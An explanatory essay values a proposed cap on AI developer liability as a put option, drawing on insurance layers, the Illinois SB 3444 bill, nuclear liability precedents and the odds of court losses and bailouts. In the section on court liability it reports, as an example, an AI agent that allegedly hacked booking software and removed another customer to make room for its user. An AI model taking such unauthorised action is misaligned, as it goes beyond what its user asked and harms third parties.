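# Valuing a government cap on AI developer liability as a put option

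## What would a government cap on AI developer liability do, and who wants one?

A cap on AI developer liability would be a legal limit on how much the developer of a powerful model could have to pay for the harm caused by one disaster. The people harmed would bear the rest, or taxpayers would if the government had promised to step in. The developer would benefit even in years when nothing went wrong, much as a homeowner benefits from fire insurance on a house that never burns. In financial terms, the cap is a put option, here a right to pass losses above a set amount to someone else. A government that grants this option for free gives away something of value, but how much is hard to say because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to work out the odds.

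### Liability, insurance and expected loss

In most legal systems, a person harmed by a company can sue it for compensation, even if they never did business with it. Lawyers call this third-party liability. It also gives companies that expect to pay for damage a reason to spend money preventing it. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that how courts will apply the existing rules to AI remains unsettled.

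However much a court awards, victims can normally collect only from the company's own assets and its insurers, not from its shareholders' personal wealth. If a chemical firm with $5 million in assets causes $50 million of damage, it pays $5 million and goes bankrupt, and its victims go without the other $45 million. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof because the award exceeds everything it owns. Every company's liability is therefore already capped, in effect, at the value of its assets, and a legal cap changes something only if it is lower.

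Companies insure against liability by paying an insurer a yearly premium to cover claims. For large risks, they usually split the cover into layers. A firm might pay the first $1 million of any claim itself (its retention), buy cover for the next $9 million from one insurer, and buy cover for the $40 million above that from a second. Each insurer pays nothing until the loss reaches the bottom of its layer, then pays every further dollar of loss up to the top. Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, so that one bad event does not ruin them.

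The price of a layer starts from its expected loss, which is the sum of each possible payment multiplied by its probability. If the $40 million layer has a 1-in-100 chance each year of paying out in full, and otherwise pays nothing, its expected loss is $400,000 a year. The insurer will charge more than that because investors want a reward for taking the risk of losing $40 million at once. Expected loss plus that extra charge is the fair value of the cover. Insurers worry that losses will be correlated. House fires in different towns average out over a year, but a flaw in one widely used AI model could hit thousands of policyholders on the same day. Insurers also worry about moral hazard, the tendency of people with cover to take less care.

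### Three designs that are easy to confuse

Suppose courts could collect $200 billion from an AI developer, counting its insurance, and Congress caps the developer's liability at $10 billion per event. In one version of the law, the government also promises to pay losses between $10 billion and $100 billion (the public layer). These figures are illustrative and match no bill.

| Design | Developer owes | Taxpayers bear | Victims bear |
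|---|---|---|---|
| Bare cap | The first $10 billion | Nothing | Everything above $10 billion |
| Cap with a public layer | The first $10 billion | Losses from $10 billion to $100 billion | Everything above $100 billion |
| Public reinsurance, no cap | The whole loss, as far as its $200 billion goes | The share of insurers' losses that the government has agreed to take | Whatever the developer and its insurers cannot pay |

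The developer pays the same under a bare cap and a cap with a public layer, because its liability stops at $10 billion in both cases. The public layer only determines who bears the losses above that amount. The subsidy to the developer, meaning the expected payments that the cap saves it, must therefore be distinguished from the cost to taxpayers. A bare cap costs the Treasury nothing but may still be worth a great deal to the developer, at the expense of future victims.

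Under public reinsurance, the government takes over part of the insurers' losses, which makes them more willing to sell cover. Unlike under a cap, a victim can still sue the developer for the full amount, and the developer can still lose everything it has. The developer has no right to stop paying at $10 billion, so it holds no put option. The reinsurance may still include a subsidy if the government charges too little for it, but Congress could remove that subsidy by raising the premium. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the US government shares insurers' losses from terrorist attacks, is roughly this kind of scheme. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the US law on nuclear accidents, combines layers of cover with a cap on liability.

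### Where policy stands in December 2026

No cap on AI developer liability appears to have become law in the United States. The best-known attempt to limit liability for mass harm is the Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). It covers "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must result from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does what would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not be liable for such harm if it had not caused it intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it, and had published a transparency report. It could also satisfy the publication requirements by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety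 requirements or by entering a testing agreement with a US federal agency.

Above its damage threshold, SB 3444 is more generous to developers than a cap. Under a $10 billion cap, a developer still pays the first $10 billion of a larger loss. Under SB 3444, a developer that met the bill's conditions could be liable for the full amount if it caused $900 million in property damage, but owe nothing if the damage reached $1.1 billion. The bill doesn't provide public money to cover the loss, so victims would bear it unless they found someone else to sue.

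*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed the bill and its rival Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic's head of state government relations called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on the defendant's state of mind, so a test of intent or recklessness sets a very low standard. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate extended the committee deadline three times, then returned the bill to its Assignments committee on May 22. Illinois later adopted a different kind of frontier AI law, which requires outside audits and incident reports. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that private parties cannot sue under that law. It is not a cap either,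 because it does not in itself block lawsuits that were already possible.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15 that the government should not give AI labs "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for". It is less clear that the labs were asking for one. Bracken (2026), in *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, points to two requests, OpenAI's earlier support for the Illinois bill and a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The waiver Amodei called for is very different from a limit on damages.

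Bessent went further on CNBC the following week, as Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*. He ruled out a "liability shield" and said the government could not absolve the labs and take the responsibility itself, which is a fair description of what a cap with a public layer would do. His example, a lab employee who warns of a 10% chance of an extinction-level event, seems to me the wrong case for the argument.

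A cap matters for disasters that cause more damage than the cap but leave courts, claimants and a solvent developer in place. It would make no difference after human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

Congress has mostly been moving towards more liability. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes senators of both parties who want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Congress could still limit liability indirectly, by overriding state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) covers a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms but also override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI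 draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft, which Trahan co-wrote, that would override them for three years. Because most American injury claims rest on state law, a broadly worded override could block lawsuits without setting a dollar cap.

The proposals for public money come from people who work on insurance. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (CSIS, 2026) favours a scheme in which each company would cover a first layer of losses privately, the industry would jointly fund a second, and the government would cover losses beyond those. CSIS wants Congress to introduce the plan in stages, because a backstop created before there are data on losses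 would be "authorized in the dark". It cites possible sizes of about $500 million for the private layer and the low tens of billions of dollars for the industry pool. The recommendation does not specify whether a developer's own liability would end where the industry pool ends, which would make the scheme a cap with a public layer rather than something closer to public reinsurance.

CSIS takes those figures from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 paper by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues on how to build a market for AI insurance. For the most extreme risks, such as AI-enabled weapons or loss of control over a system, they suggest a mutual insurer owned by the developers, catastrophe bonds, "bespoke liability regimes" and government backstops. Many of the people behind these ideas have a stake in them. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which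 sells AI insurance, and his co-authors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI. The nonprofit Fathom, which sponsored the CSIS paper, developed the independent verification bodies that CSIS recommends, and one of its staff is a co-author of the insurance paper. That is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but not to assume that they all agree. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and another co-author of the insurance paper, told Munis that the Illinois bill's approach was "pretty indefensible".

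### The case for a cap and the case against

Supporters of a cap argue first that it would make AI liability easier to insure. An insurer can set aside money for a loss with a known maximum, and lenders and investors can plan around one. Private cover for AI is thin at present. CSIS puts the ceiling for specialty policies at about $50 million per customer and OpenAI's total cover at a reported $300 million or so, and more than 60 insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from policies. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the exclusions mostly concern businesses that use AI. A cap for developers would not help a hospital whose policy no longer covers AI, and might even leave the hospital as the only party worth suing. Two insurance scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, expect the market to grow without help, as the one for cyber insurance did, and CSIS concedes that recent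 products partly support this view. Supporters also argue that a new industry with large public benefits should not have to risk its survival on one accident, and they usually cite nuclear power as the precedent. But a developer that can pay $200 billion does not obviously need the protection given to a new industry.

Opponents see a cap as a hidden subsidy. Congress would vote no money for it, and the cost would show up only after a disaster, when victims were not fully compensated or the Treasury paid. Opponents also expect developers to take less care. If a developer's liability is capped at $10 billion, a measure that would turn a $90 billion disaster into a $30 billion one saves it nothing in damages, so it needs some other reason to pay for the measure. Bessent's view that liability is the best safety guard rests on this reasoning. Reputation, regulation and the wish not to hurt anyone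 also give developers reasons to take care, so they would not necessarily stop. But CSIS itself reports a warning from Trout and colleagues that the terrorism scheme works in practice as a subsidy and has encouraged moral hazard, and that scheme does not even cap anyone's liability.

Both cases depend on how much the cap is worth. If it saves the developer $2 million a year in expected payments, the subsidy is trivial for a firm of its size, and the damage to incentives is probably small. If it saves $5 billion a year, the law is a major industrial subsidy and removes a major reason to invest in safety. A government's promise to pay has a value on the day it is made, even if no payment is ever needed, just as a year of fire insurance is worth its premium even if there is no fire. CSIS's argument that its backstop "would never trigger and thus would cost nothing" if the private market copes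 is therefore true only of the cash paid out.

The more firmly supporters of a cap insist that developers cannot carry the largest losses, the bigger the subsidy seems to be. Supporters can reply that insurers charge much more when they cannot estimate a risk, so private cover may be unaffordable even where the expected loss is modest, and a government with ample funds might carry the same risk at lower cost. Judging that reply requires separate figures for the expected loss and the insurers' extra charge, but a premium quote gives only their sum.

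## Why is a liability cap a put option?

A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price, called the strike. Suppose a car dealer promises to buy a car back from its owner in three years for $15,000, if the owner wants to sell. If similar cars then sell for $9,000, the promise is worth $6,000. If they sell for $18,000, the owner doesn't use the promise and loses nothing. The owner has a put with a strike of $15,000, and the dealer, who may have to pay, is the writer of the option. The put pays max(15,000 − price, 0), which is the larger of 15,000 − price and zero.

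Now suppose the manufacturer already buys back any of its cars, in any condition, for $5,000. The dealer's promise is then worth less, because the owner could never have ended up with less than $5,000 anyway. It adds nothing while the price stays above $15,000, adds more as the price falls towards $5,000, and never adds more than $10,000. Traders call this a put spread, which is a put at the higher strike minus a put at the lower one. Bankruptcy law already gives a company's owners a floor much like the manufacturer's offer, and a liability cap raises it.

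### Deriving the put spread

A is the value of the assets that courts could collect from the developer and its insurers after a disaster, and L is the harm for which courts would hold the developer liable. The developer's net worth is then X = A − L. If A is $200 billion, a $50 billion liability leaves X at $150 billion, while a $1 trillion liability leaves X at −$800 billion. In the second case, the owners lose the company but do not pay the $800 billion shortfall.

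*Capital adequacy tests and limited liability of financial institutions* (Koch-Medina, Moreno-Bromberg and Munari, 2014) defines X in the same way for banks and insurers, and calls the shortfall max(−X, 0) the owners' "option to default". Since −X equals L − A, the option pays max(L − A, 0). It is a put on the developer's net worth with a strike of zero, because the owners can hand over a company with negative net worth as if its net worth were zero.

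A cap of C = $10 billion changes the strike to A − C, or $190 billion. The developer now pays min(L, C), the smaller of the loss and the cap, so it always keeps at least that amount. A put on X with this strike pays max((A − C) − X, 0). Since X = A − L, this equals max(L − C, 0), the part of the loss above the cap.

The developer cannot use both puts on the same loss, so the cap adds only the difference between them, max(L − C, 0) − max(L − A, 0). The part of a loss above any threshold is the whole loss less the part below it, so the first term equals L − min(L, C) and the second equals L − min(L, A). The two Ls cancel, leaving

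min(L, A) − min(L, C).

This is what the developer would have paid without the cap, less what it pays with it.

| Loss (L) | Net worth with no legal protection (X) | Developer pays without the cap | Developer pays with the cap | Cap saves the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $195 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | Nothing |
| $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion | $10 billion | $40 billion |
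| $200 billion | $0 | $200 billion | $10 billion | $190 billion |
| $1 trillion | −$800 billion | $200 billion | $10 billion | $190 billion |

The saving stops growing at $190 billion because bankruptcy would have spared the developer everything beyond its $200 billion. The formula also applies only when C is below A. A start-up with $2 billion gains nothing from a $10 billion cap because it could never pay that much, so the same statute is worth most to the richest developers. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends capping AI developers' liability well above what they could be expected to pay, and requiring them to carry insurance. A cap that high would add no put spread, and the compulsory insurance would increase what victims could collect.

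The payoff can also be written as a call option on the loss. A call is the right to buy at a fixed price, the strike, and it pays when the value of the asset rises above that price. With A fixed, each extra dollar of loss reduces the developer's net worth by a dollar, so a put on X is equivalent to a call on L. The cap gives the developer a call on the loss with a strike of $10 billion, replacing the call at $200 billion that bankruptcy already provided. Cummins, Lewis and Phillips (1999), in *Pricing Excess-of-Loss Reinsurance Contracts against Catastrophic Loss*, write the payoff of a proposed federal reinsurance contract in the same form, as one call minus another at a higher strike. Wacek points out in *Application of the Option Market Paradigm to the Solution of Insurance Problems* that this call spread is an ordinary layer of insurance. An underwriter would describe the cap as $190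 billion of free cover above a $10 billion retention.

### Dividing the bill

Suppose that each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster causing $1 trillion of harm, and no chance of any other loss. Without a cap, the developer pays its $200 billion and the victims are not compensated for the other $800 billion. With a $10 billion cap, the developer saves $190 billion if the disaster happens, so its expected saving is one-thousandth of that, or $190 million a year.

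If the government has promised to pay the part of the losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, taxpayers pay $90 billion after the disaster, or $90 million a year in expectation. Victims receive $10 billion from the developer and $90 billion from the government. Without the cap they would have received $200 billion, so they lose $100 billion, or $100 million a year in expectation. The developer's $190 million gain is the sum of the taxpayers' cost and the victims' loss.

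If the public limit, U, rises to $1 trillion, taxpayers pay $990 billion after the disaster, or $990 million a year in expectation. The developer still pays $10 billion and still gains $190 million a year. But the victims receive the full $1 trillion instead of $200 billion, so they gain $800 million a year.

| Upper limit of public payments (U) | Developer | Taxpayers | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
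| No public layer | Gains $190 million | Pay nothing | Lose $190 million |
| $100 billion | Gains $190 million | Pay $90 million | Lose $100 million |
| $200 billion | Gains $190 million | Pay $190 million | Neither gain nor lose |
| $1 trillion | Gains $190 million | Pay $990 million | Gain $800 million |

"The subsidy" can therefore mean what the developer saves, what taxpayers pay, or what victims lose. With a public limit of $100 billion, a budget official who put the subsidy at $90 million and an economist who put it at $190 million could both be right. With a limit of $1 trillion, calling the whole $990 million a gift to the AI industry would overstate the industry's gain about fivefold, because most of the money would go to people whom a bankrupt developer could not have paid. The taxpayers' cost is guaranteed to match the developer's gain only when U equals A, here $200 billion, because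 the government then takes over exactly the payments that the cap excuses the developer from making.

The split also depends on the size of the loss. After a $50 billion loss, with the public limit back at $100 billion, the developer saves $40 billion, taxpayers pay that full amount, and victims lose nothing from the cap. Estimating who pays for a cap therefore requires the odds of a disaster and the odds of losses of each size.

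### Who writes the option, and what it is worth in a quiet year

Under a bare cap, future victims write the developer's new option. Nobody knows who they will be, and nobody pays them for taking on the risk. If a public layer is added with a limit of $100 billion, the government writes the part of the put spread that covers losses from $10 billion to $100 billion, and the victims write the part from $100 billion to $200 billion.

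At a limit of $1 trillion, the government takes over the victims' entire position, including the part they would hold even without a cap. Bankruptcy alone spares the developer $800 billion in the example, or $800 million a year in expectation. *Cost-of-capital valuation with risky assets* (2025) calls the equivalent gain to the shareholders of a company managing insurance claims "the value of the limited liability option". Victims write that option for every company that could harm them. The government's $990 million consists of this $800 million plus the $190 million that the cap adds.

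Under public reinsurance without a liability cap, the government instead writes a call spread for insurers. Cummins and colleagues priced a scheme in which the government would sell up to 1,000 contracts a year against hurricanes, earthquakes and volcanic activity. Each contract would pay $1 million for every $1 billion by which the insurance industry's losses from a single disaster exceeded $25 billion, up to a maximum of $25 million. The buyer would pay a premium for a year of this coverage, whereas a developer protected by a statutory cap need not pay anything.

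Like fire insurance, the option has value even in a year without a disaster, because nobody can know in advance that there will be none. The cap reduces both the liability a developer has to insure and the risk to its lenders. At $190 million a year, the expected saving over a decade is $1.9 billion before discounting, although the most likely outcome is that the cap never applies in that time.

Economists routinely value guarantees before anyone makes a claim on them. Miller (2024), in *How Much Would It Cost to Guarantee Debt for All Publicly Traded US Corporations?*, used Robert Merton's 1977 result that a debt guarantee is a put option on the firm's assets. He estimated that a government guarantee for the companies he studied was worth about $6 billion in the median quarter, but $983 billion in early 2009, at the height of the financial crisis.

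A government backstop can bring in revenue even if the government charges too little for the risk. Supporters of a federal backstop for AI sometimes cite such revenue, and Trout and colleagues note that the Price-Anderson system for nuclear accidents has produced a modest net amount for the government. But a dealer who charges for a promise to buy back cars also shows a profit if he has never had to buy one back. The revenue would be evidence that the government had charged enough only if it covered a period long enough to include a fair share of disasters, and no available record is that long for events expected once in a thousand years.

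### Losses that stop at the owner's last dollar

The economics behind the option view predates the debate about AI. Sinn (1982), in *Kinked Utility and the Demand for Human Wealth and Liability Insurance*, started from the fact that people cannot lose more than they have. In practice they keep more than nothing, because welfare systems guarantee a minimum standard of living, whose value Sinn called M. Someone whose wealth after a loss would be V therefore ends up with the larger of V and M, and other people bear the rest of the loss. A liability cap puts a developer in the same position, with a guaranteed minimum wealth of A − C, or $190 billion, in place of M.

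Sinn showed that even cautious people might refuse liability insurance priced at the expected loss. The insurer has to charge for the whole loss, while the buyer cares only about the part they would otherwise have to pay. Sinn cited California doctors, many of whom dropped their malpractice cover in the early 1970s after courts sharply raised awards and premiums rose in response.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, illustrates the same idea with numbers. A person with $30,000 who bought full cover against a $100,000 liability would spend 70% of the premium on losses they would never have borne. In Shavell's other example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the utility could lose no more than its assets. Simkovic (2018), in *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown*, observes that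 a profit-maximising nuclear operator of that size would be indifferent between causing $120 million and $120 billion of damage. He describes limited liability as insurance that the public provides almost free, against any risk and with no upper limit, on terms no private insurer would offer at any price.

A bare cap is comparable to liability insurance except that it pays the injured party nothing. Sinn remarked that no insurer sells a policy protecting only the buyer's own share of the loss, which is the effect of a bare cap. It protects the developer from losses between $10 billion and $200 billion, and victims receive nothing for that part of their losses. A $190 billion liability policy above the same $10 billion retention would protect the developer equally well, but victims would still receive their $200 billion.

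Both kinds of limit exist in nuclear power. Eberl and Jus, in *Evaluating policies to attain the optimal exposure to nuclear risk*, distinguish operators whose liability is capped by law from those whose liability is limited in practice by their equity. Equity is only a rough proxy for A, which also includes insurance. Some of their figures, from 2011 and early 2012, are below.

| Country or operator | Where liability stopped | What set the limit |
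|---|---|---|
| France | €91 million per plant | Law |
| United Kingdom | £140 million | Law |
| China | 300 million yuan | Law |
| United States | $375 million (first layer only) | Law |
| E.ON, Germany | €39.6 billion | The company's equity |
| RWE, Germany | €9.9 billion | The company's equity |
| Alpiq, Switzerland | 7.8 billion Swiss francs | The company's equity |
| TEPCO, Japan | 2.6 trillion yen | The company's equity |

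A legal cap can be a tiny fraction of what a large operator could pay. If E.ON had operated under the French limit, the cap could have saved it up to about €39.5 billion in one accident. The American figure understates the US limit, because the industry also had to contribute up to $112 million per reactor after an accident, which brought the total to about $12 billion. Trout and colleagues give more recent figures of about $500 million for the first layer and $13 billion for the industry's layer.

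TEPCO had no legal cap on its liability when its Fukushima plant failed in 2011, but that did not ensure full payment for the damage. Estimates of the damage ran as high as $250 billion, while TEPCO's equity was 2.6 trillion yen. Eberl and Jus convert that equity to about $19 billion. At the exchange rate of the time, roughly 80 yen to the dollar, it was nearer $32 billion, but either figure is less than a seventh of the top estimate. The Japanese government kept the company running by providing financial support in return for an annual fee.

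Society bears any losses above the limit, as Eberl and Jus say, and "society" includes both taxpayers and uncompensated victims. Valaquenta's *Of Equitable Liability*, a working paper from April 2026, calls free limited liability a "zero-premium legal put". Shareholders already have this put, which has a strike of zero. A cap on AI liability would raise the strike.

### Where the analogy strains

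Unlike a traded option, a liability cap is not a contract. The dealer agreed to buy back the car, and could have asked for a fee or insisted on regular servicing, but the victims of a future disaster never agreed to the cap. Eberl and Jus propose that the government charge nuclear operators a fee on the public's behalf, because the risk falls on so many people that each would leave the negotiating to others. Without a contract, the developer's protection also lasts only as long as Congress leaves the law alone, so a cap should be worth somewhat less than the same promise from a reliable private seller.

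The option also has no fixed expiry date. Congress has repeatedly renewed the Price-Anderson Act, including for 20 years in 2005. The $190 million in the example is the value of one year's protection, and the value of the whole cap depends on how long people expect it to last. Because the cap applies to each event separately, the developer could also use it more than once. But a second $1 trillion disaster would reduce its total saving from $190 billion to $180 billion. The developer would pay another $10 billion under the cap, whereas without the cap the first disaster would already have bankrupted it, leaving nothing to pay towards the second.

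Finally, the option has no traded underlying asset. The car owner can look up what similar cars sell for, but nobody buys or sells a developer's net worth after a hypothetical catastrophe, and courts might take years after a real one to settle how much the developer owed. This affects the option's price but not the algebra, which only describes who pays what once the loss is known. Someone who writes an option on a traded share can offset most of the risk by trading the share. Wacek notes that insurers cannot hedge claims this way, and so may add a charge for the remaining risk. The $190 million a year is the expected loss without that charge.

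## What would the developer have paid, and done, without the cap?

The $190 million a year in the running example is the difference between what the developer pays with the cap and what it would have paid without one. The statute sets the first amount, but the second depends on how courts, Congress and the developer would have acted without the cap. So far the example assumes that a court would hold the developer liable for the whole $1 trillion, that claimants would collect all $200 billion of its assets, and that the government would not help. Changing those assumptions can alter the subsidy as much as changing the odds of disaster can.

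### Three baselines

Economists who study accidents often start from an ideal world in which whoever causes harm pays for all of it. Compared with that world, the developer with a cap pays $990 billion less after the disaster, or an average of $990 million a year if the annual chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. Bankruptcy would spare the developer $800 billion of that $990 billion even without the cap.

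Under existing law, with finite assets, the cap saves the developer $190 million a year if it is certain to lose in court. If its chance of losing is instead q, the subsidy falls to q × $190 million, because a developer that wins pays nothing with or without a cap. If q is 0.3, the subsidy is $57 million a year.

The remaining baseline assumes a chance r that the government would rescue the developer after it had lost, by paying everything above the first $10 billion. The cap helps the developer only when no rescue would have come, so the subsidy is (1 − r) × q × $190 million. The values of q and r below are illustrative.

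| What would have happened without the cap | Average saving if the disaster happens | Subsidy per year |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for all the harm | $990 billion | $990 million |
| Developer pays up to its $200 billion, and is certain to lose in court | $190 billion | $190 million |
| The same, with a 30% chance of losing | $57 billion | $57 million |
| The same, with a 50% chance of rescue after losing | $28.5 billion | $28.5 million |

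The largest figure is about 35 times the smallest. An analyst who kept the baseline fixed would have to lower the assumed odds of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 35,000 to get the same drop.

The $990 million measures how far the developer is from bearing the cost of the harm it might do. It is not the value of the statute alone, because bankruptcy law would still limit what the developer pays if the cap were repealed. The natural baseline for a vote on a cap is current law. It is harder to decide whether that baseline should include a rescue that nobody has promised.

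### Would the developer lose in court?

In a $1 trillion disaster, a cap would save the developer $190 billion if the developer would otherwise be held liable, and nothing if it would not. Liability can be unclear when an AI agent causes the harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian man who wanted a place in a full fitness class, and whose AI agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed another customer to make room. That customer could blame the user, who had not asked for a hack, or the company that built the model, which had no part in the booking.

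American courts have decided too few such cases for anyone to estimate q from a record of verdicts. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland it was unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps remain, especially for model developers. The main US hacking law helps little because it requires proof of intent. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Gabriel Weil warned an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

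The most familiar route to compensation is a negligence claim, in which the victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts ask a narrow question about care. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. A court would similarly ask whether a developer had run the standard tests, but probably not whether it should have built the model at all. A developer that followed industry practice might therefore owe nothing after a catastrophe. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.

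Strict liability would make the developer pay however careful it had been. Courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but courts are reluctant to add to the list and usually don't apply the rule to a dangerous object once its maker has sold it. Product liability is another possibility, though most courts that have considered the matter have not treated software as a product unless it was part of a physical one. However, UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes a recent case, Garcia v. Character.AI, in which the court let a product liability claim against a chatbot developer proceed, though the claimant still had to prove it.

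Causation could be just as hard to prove. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. The developer would normally escape liability if the criminal's misuse was unforeseeable, but van der Merwe and colleagues describe foreseeability as a pliable concept. They expect states to differ over AI misuse, as states have over gun makers' liability for mass shootings. Some judges also limit liability for very large harms because they think an enormous award is unfair, which could lower q for the disasters that a cap covers.

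The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a strict liability bill for catastrophic harm. The Institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only the labs can see the evidence, and that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms. The lack of access to evidence is a good reason to expect a low q. The contracts matter less for victims who didn't sign them, since a company's duty of care to those victims doesn't depend on what it agreed with its customers.

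A court can also divide the blame, and a 30% share of the blame affects the cap's value differently from a 30% chance of losing. If the developer were responsible for 30% of the $1 trillion, it would owe $300 billion, which is still more than it has, so the cap would save it the full $190 billion. With a 1% share, it would owe $10 billion and the cap would save it nothing. But in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil explains that some states let a claimant collect the whole award from any one of the liable defendants, who must then seek contributions from the others. Under that rule, even a 1% share could cost a rich developer everything it has if the other defendants had no money.

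Lawmakers may settle some of this before a disaster happens. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). It removes that defence but leaves open how to divide the damages. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further and hold them liable even if they had taken reasonable care. In Germany, a court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check for themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). The court treated the summaries as Google's own expression, which differs from holding a developer liable for what a customer's agent did.

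A statute might also combine a cap with strict liability, as *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* recommends, based on the model of nuclear power. In the running example, the developer would then be certain to pay $10 billion after the disaster, instead of having a 30% chance of paying $200 billion under existing law. Its average payment after the disaster would fall from $60 billion to $10 billion, a subsidy of $50 million a year. If q were below 5%, the package would cost the developer money. Anyone valuing a cap therefore has to value the whole statute, including any change to the rules on who is liable.

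### Would the government have stepped in anyway?

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that governments cannot credibly promise to refuse a bailout of a critical sector or to deny relief to victims. Japan, for example, supported TEPCO after the Fukushima accident. If Trout is right, the public already carries some of the risk, even without a cap.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether frontier AI has become too big to fail. A rescue would require a disaster large enough to trigger an emergency response, and a government that saw the industry as critical to the economy or national security. Trout thinks the possible disasters are large enough, and that administrations of both parties increasingly see the industry as critical. The government could give money to a bankrupt developer, but it could also pay for the emergency response,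 or offer the developer cheap loans or generous contracts while it recovered.

Politicians deny that they would do this. Schiff (2026), in *No AI company is too big to fail*, tells investors that there will be no taxpayer-funded bailout, but suspects that they expect one like that of 2008. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for one. Both worry mainly about a financial crash in which AI investments fail to pay off, and a government might respond differently to a company that had just killed thousands of people. Their warnings suggest that a rescue is plausible, but neither source gives a value for r.

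The government could also rescue a developer without rescuing its owners, by keeping its data centres running and compensating its victims but leaving its shareholders with nothing. A cap would have saved those shareholders $190 billion, so that kind of rescue should not count towards r. Trout looked briefly at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 and found that the companies relied on public emergency services and money, but seem to have received quite limited charity. He also notes that a bailout becomes less likely if a disaster turns the public and regulators against the industry, as happened to nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Fukushima.

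Supporters of a cap can argue that if the government would rescue the developer anyway, a cap only puts an existing guarantee in writing. With r at 0.9, the cap's subsidy in the example is just $5.7 million a year. That figure is correct, but the developer still avoids $57 million a year in expected payments. The calculation attributes the other $51.3 million to a guarantee that Congress never voted on.

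Writing the guarantee down could have one advantage: as Trout and colleagues point out, a government that commits itself in advance can demand security measures, transparency or premiums in return. With a bare cap, the government gets none of these. It also has a weaker position after a disaster, when it could otherwise have made its help conditional on a fee, as Japan did with TEPCO. And a bare cap leaves the cost with victims, whereas taxpayers would normally fund a rescue. The argument that a cap formalises an existing guarantee is therefore more persuasive for a cap with a public layer and a price than for a bare cap.

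### Harm that no court could compensate

The cap's $190 billion saving depends on someone being able to collect damages from the developer. If a catastrophe destroyed the legal system or killed everyone, the saving would be zero. Trout notes that governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks, so a public layer would be equally useless.

On AXRP, Weil says "practically non-compensable" harm includes human extinction, the collapse of the legal system, and harm for which the award would be too large to collect. A cap is worth nothing to the developer in the first two cases but has its full value in the third.

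Weil gives the example of a system with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of causing human extinction. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure that US regulators use, a million deaths are a loss of $10 trillion, so the first risk has an expected loss of $1 billion. The extinction risk adds $80 billion, if eight billion lives are valued the same way and future generations are ignored. The cap would save the developer $190 billion if the million people died, which is $19 million in expectation, and nothing if humanity went extinct. This subsidy is about one four-thousandth of the $81 billion in expected harm, so a small subsidy doesn't show that the developer's activities are safe. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes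 where compensation would not be feasible.

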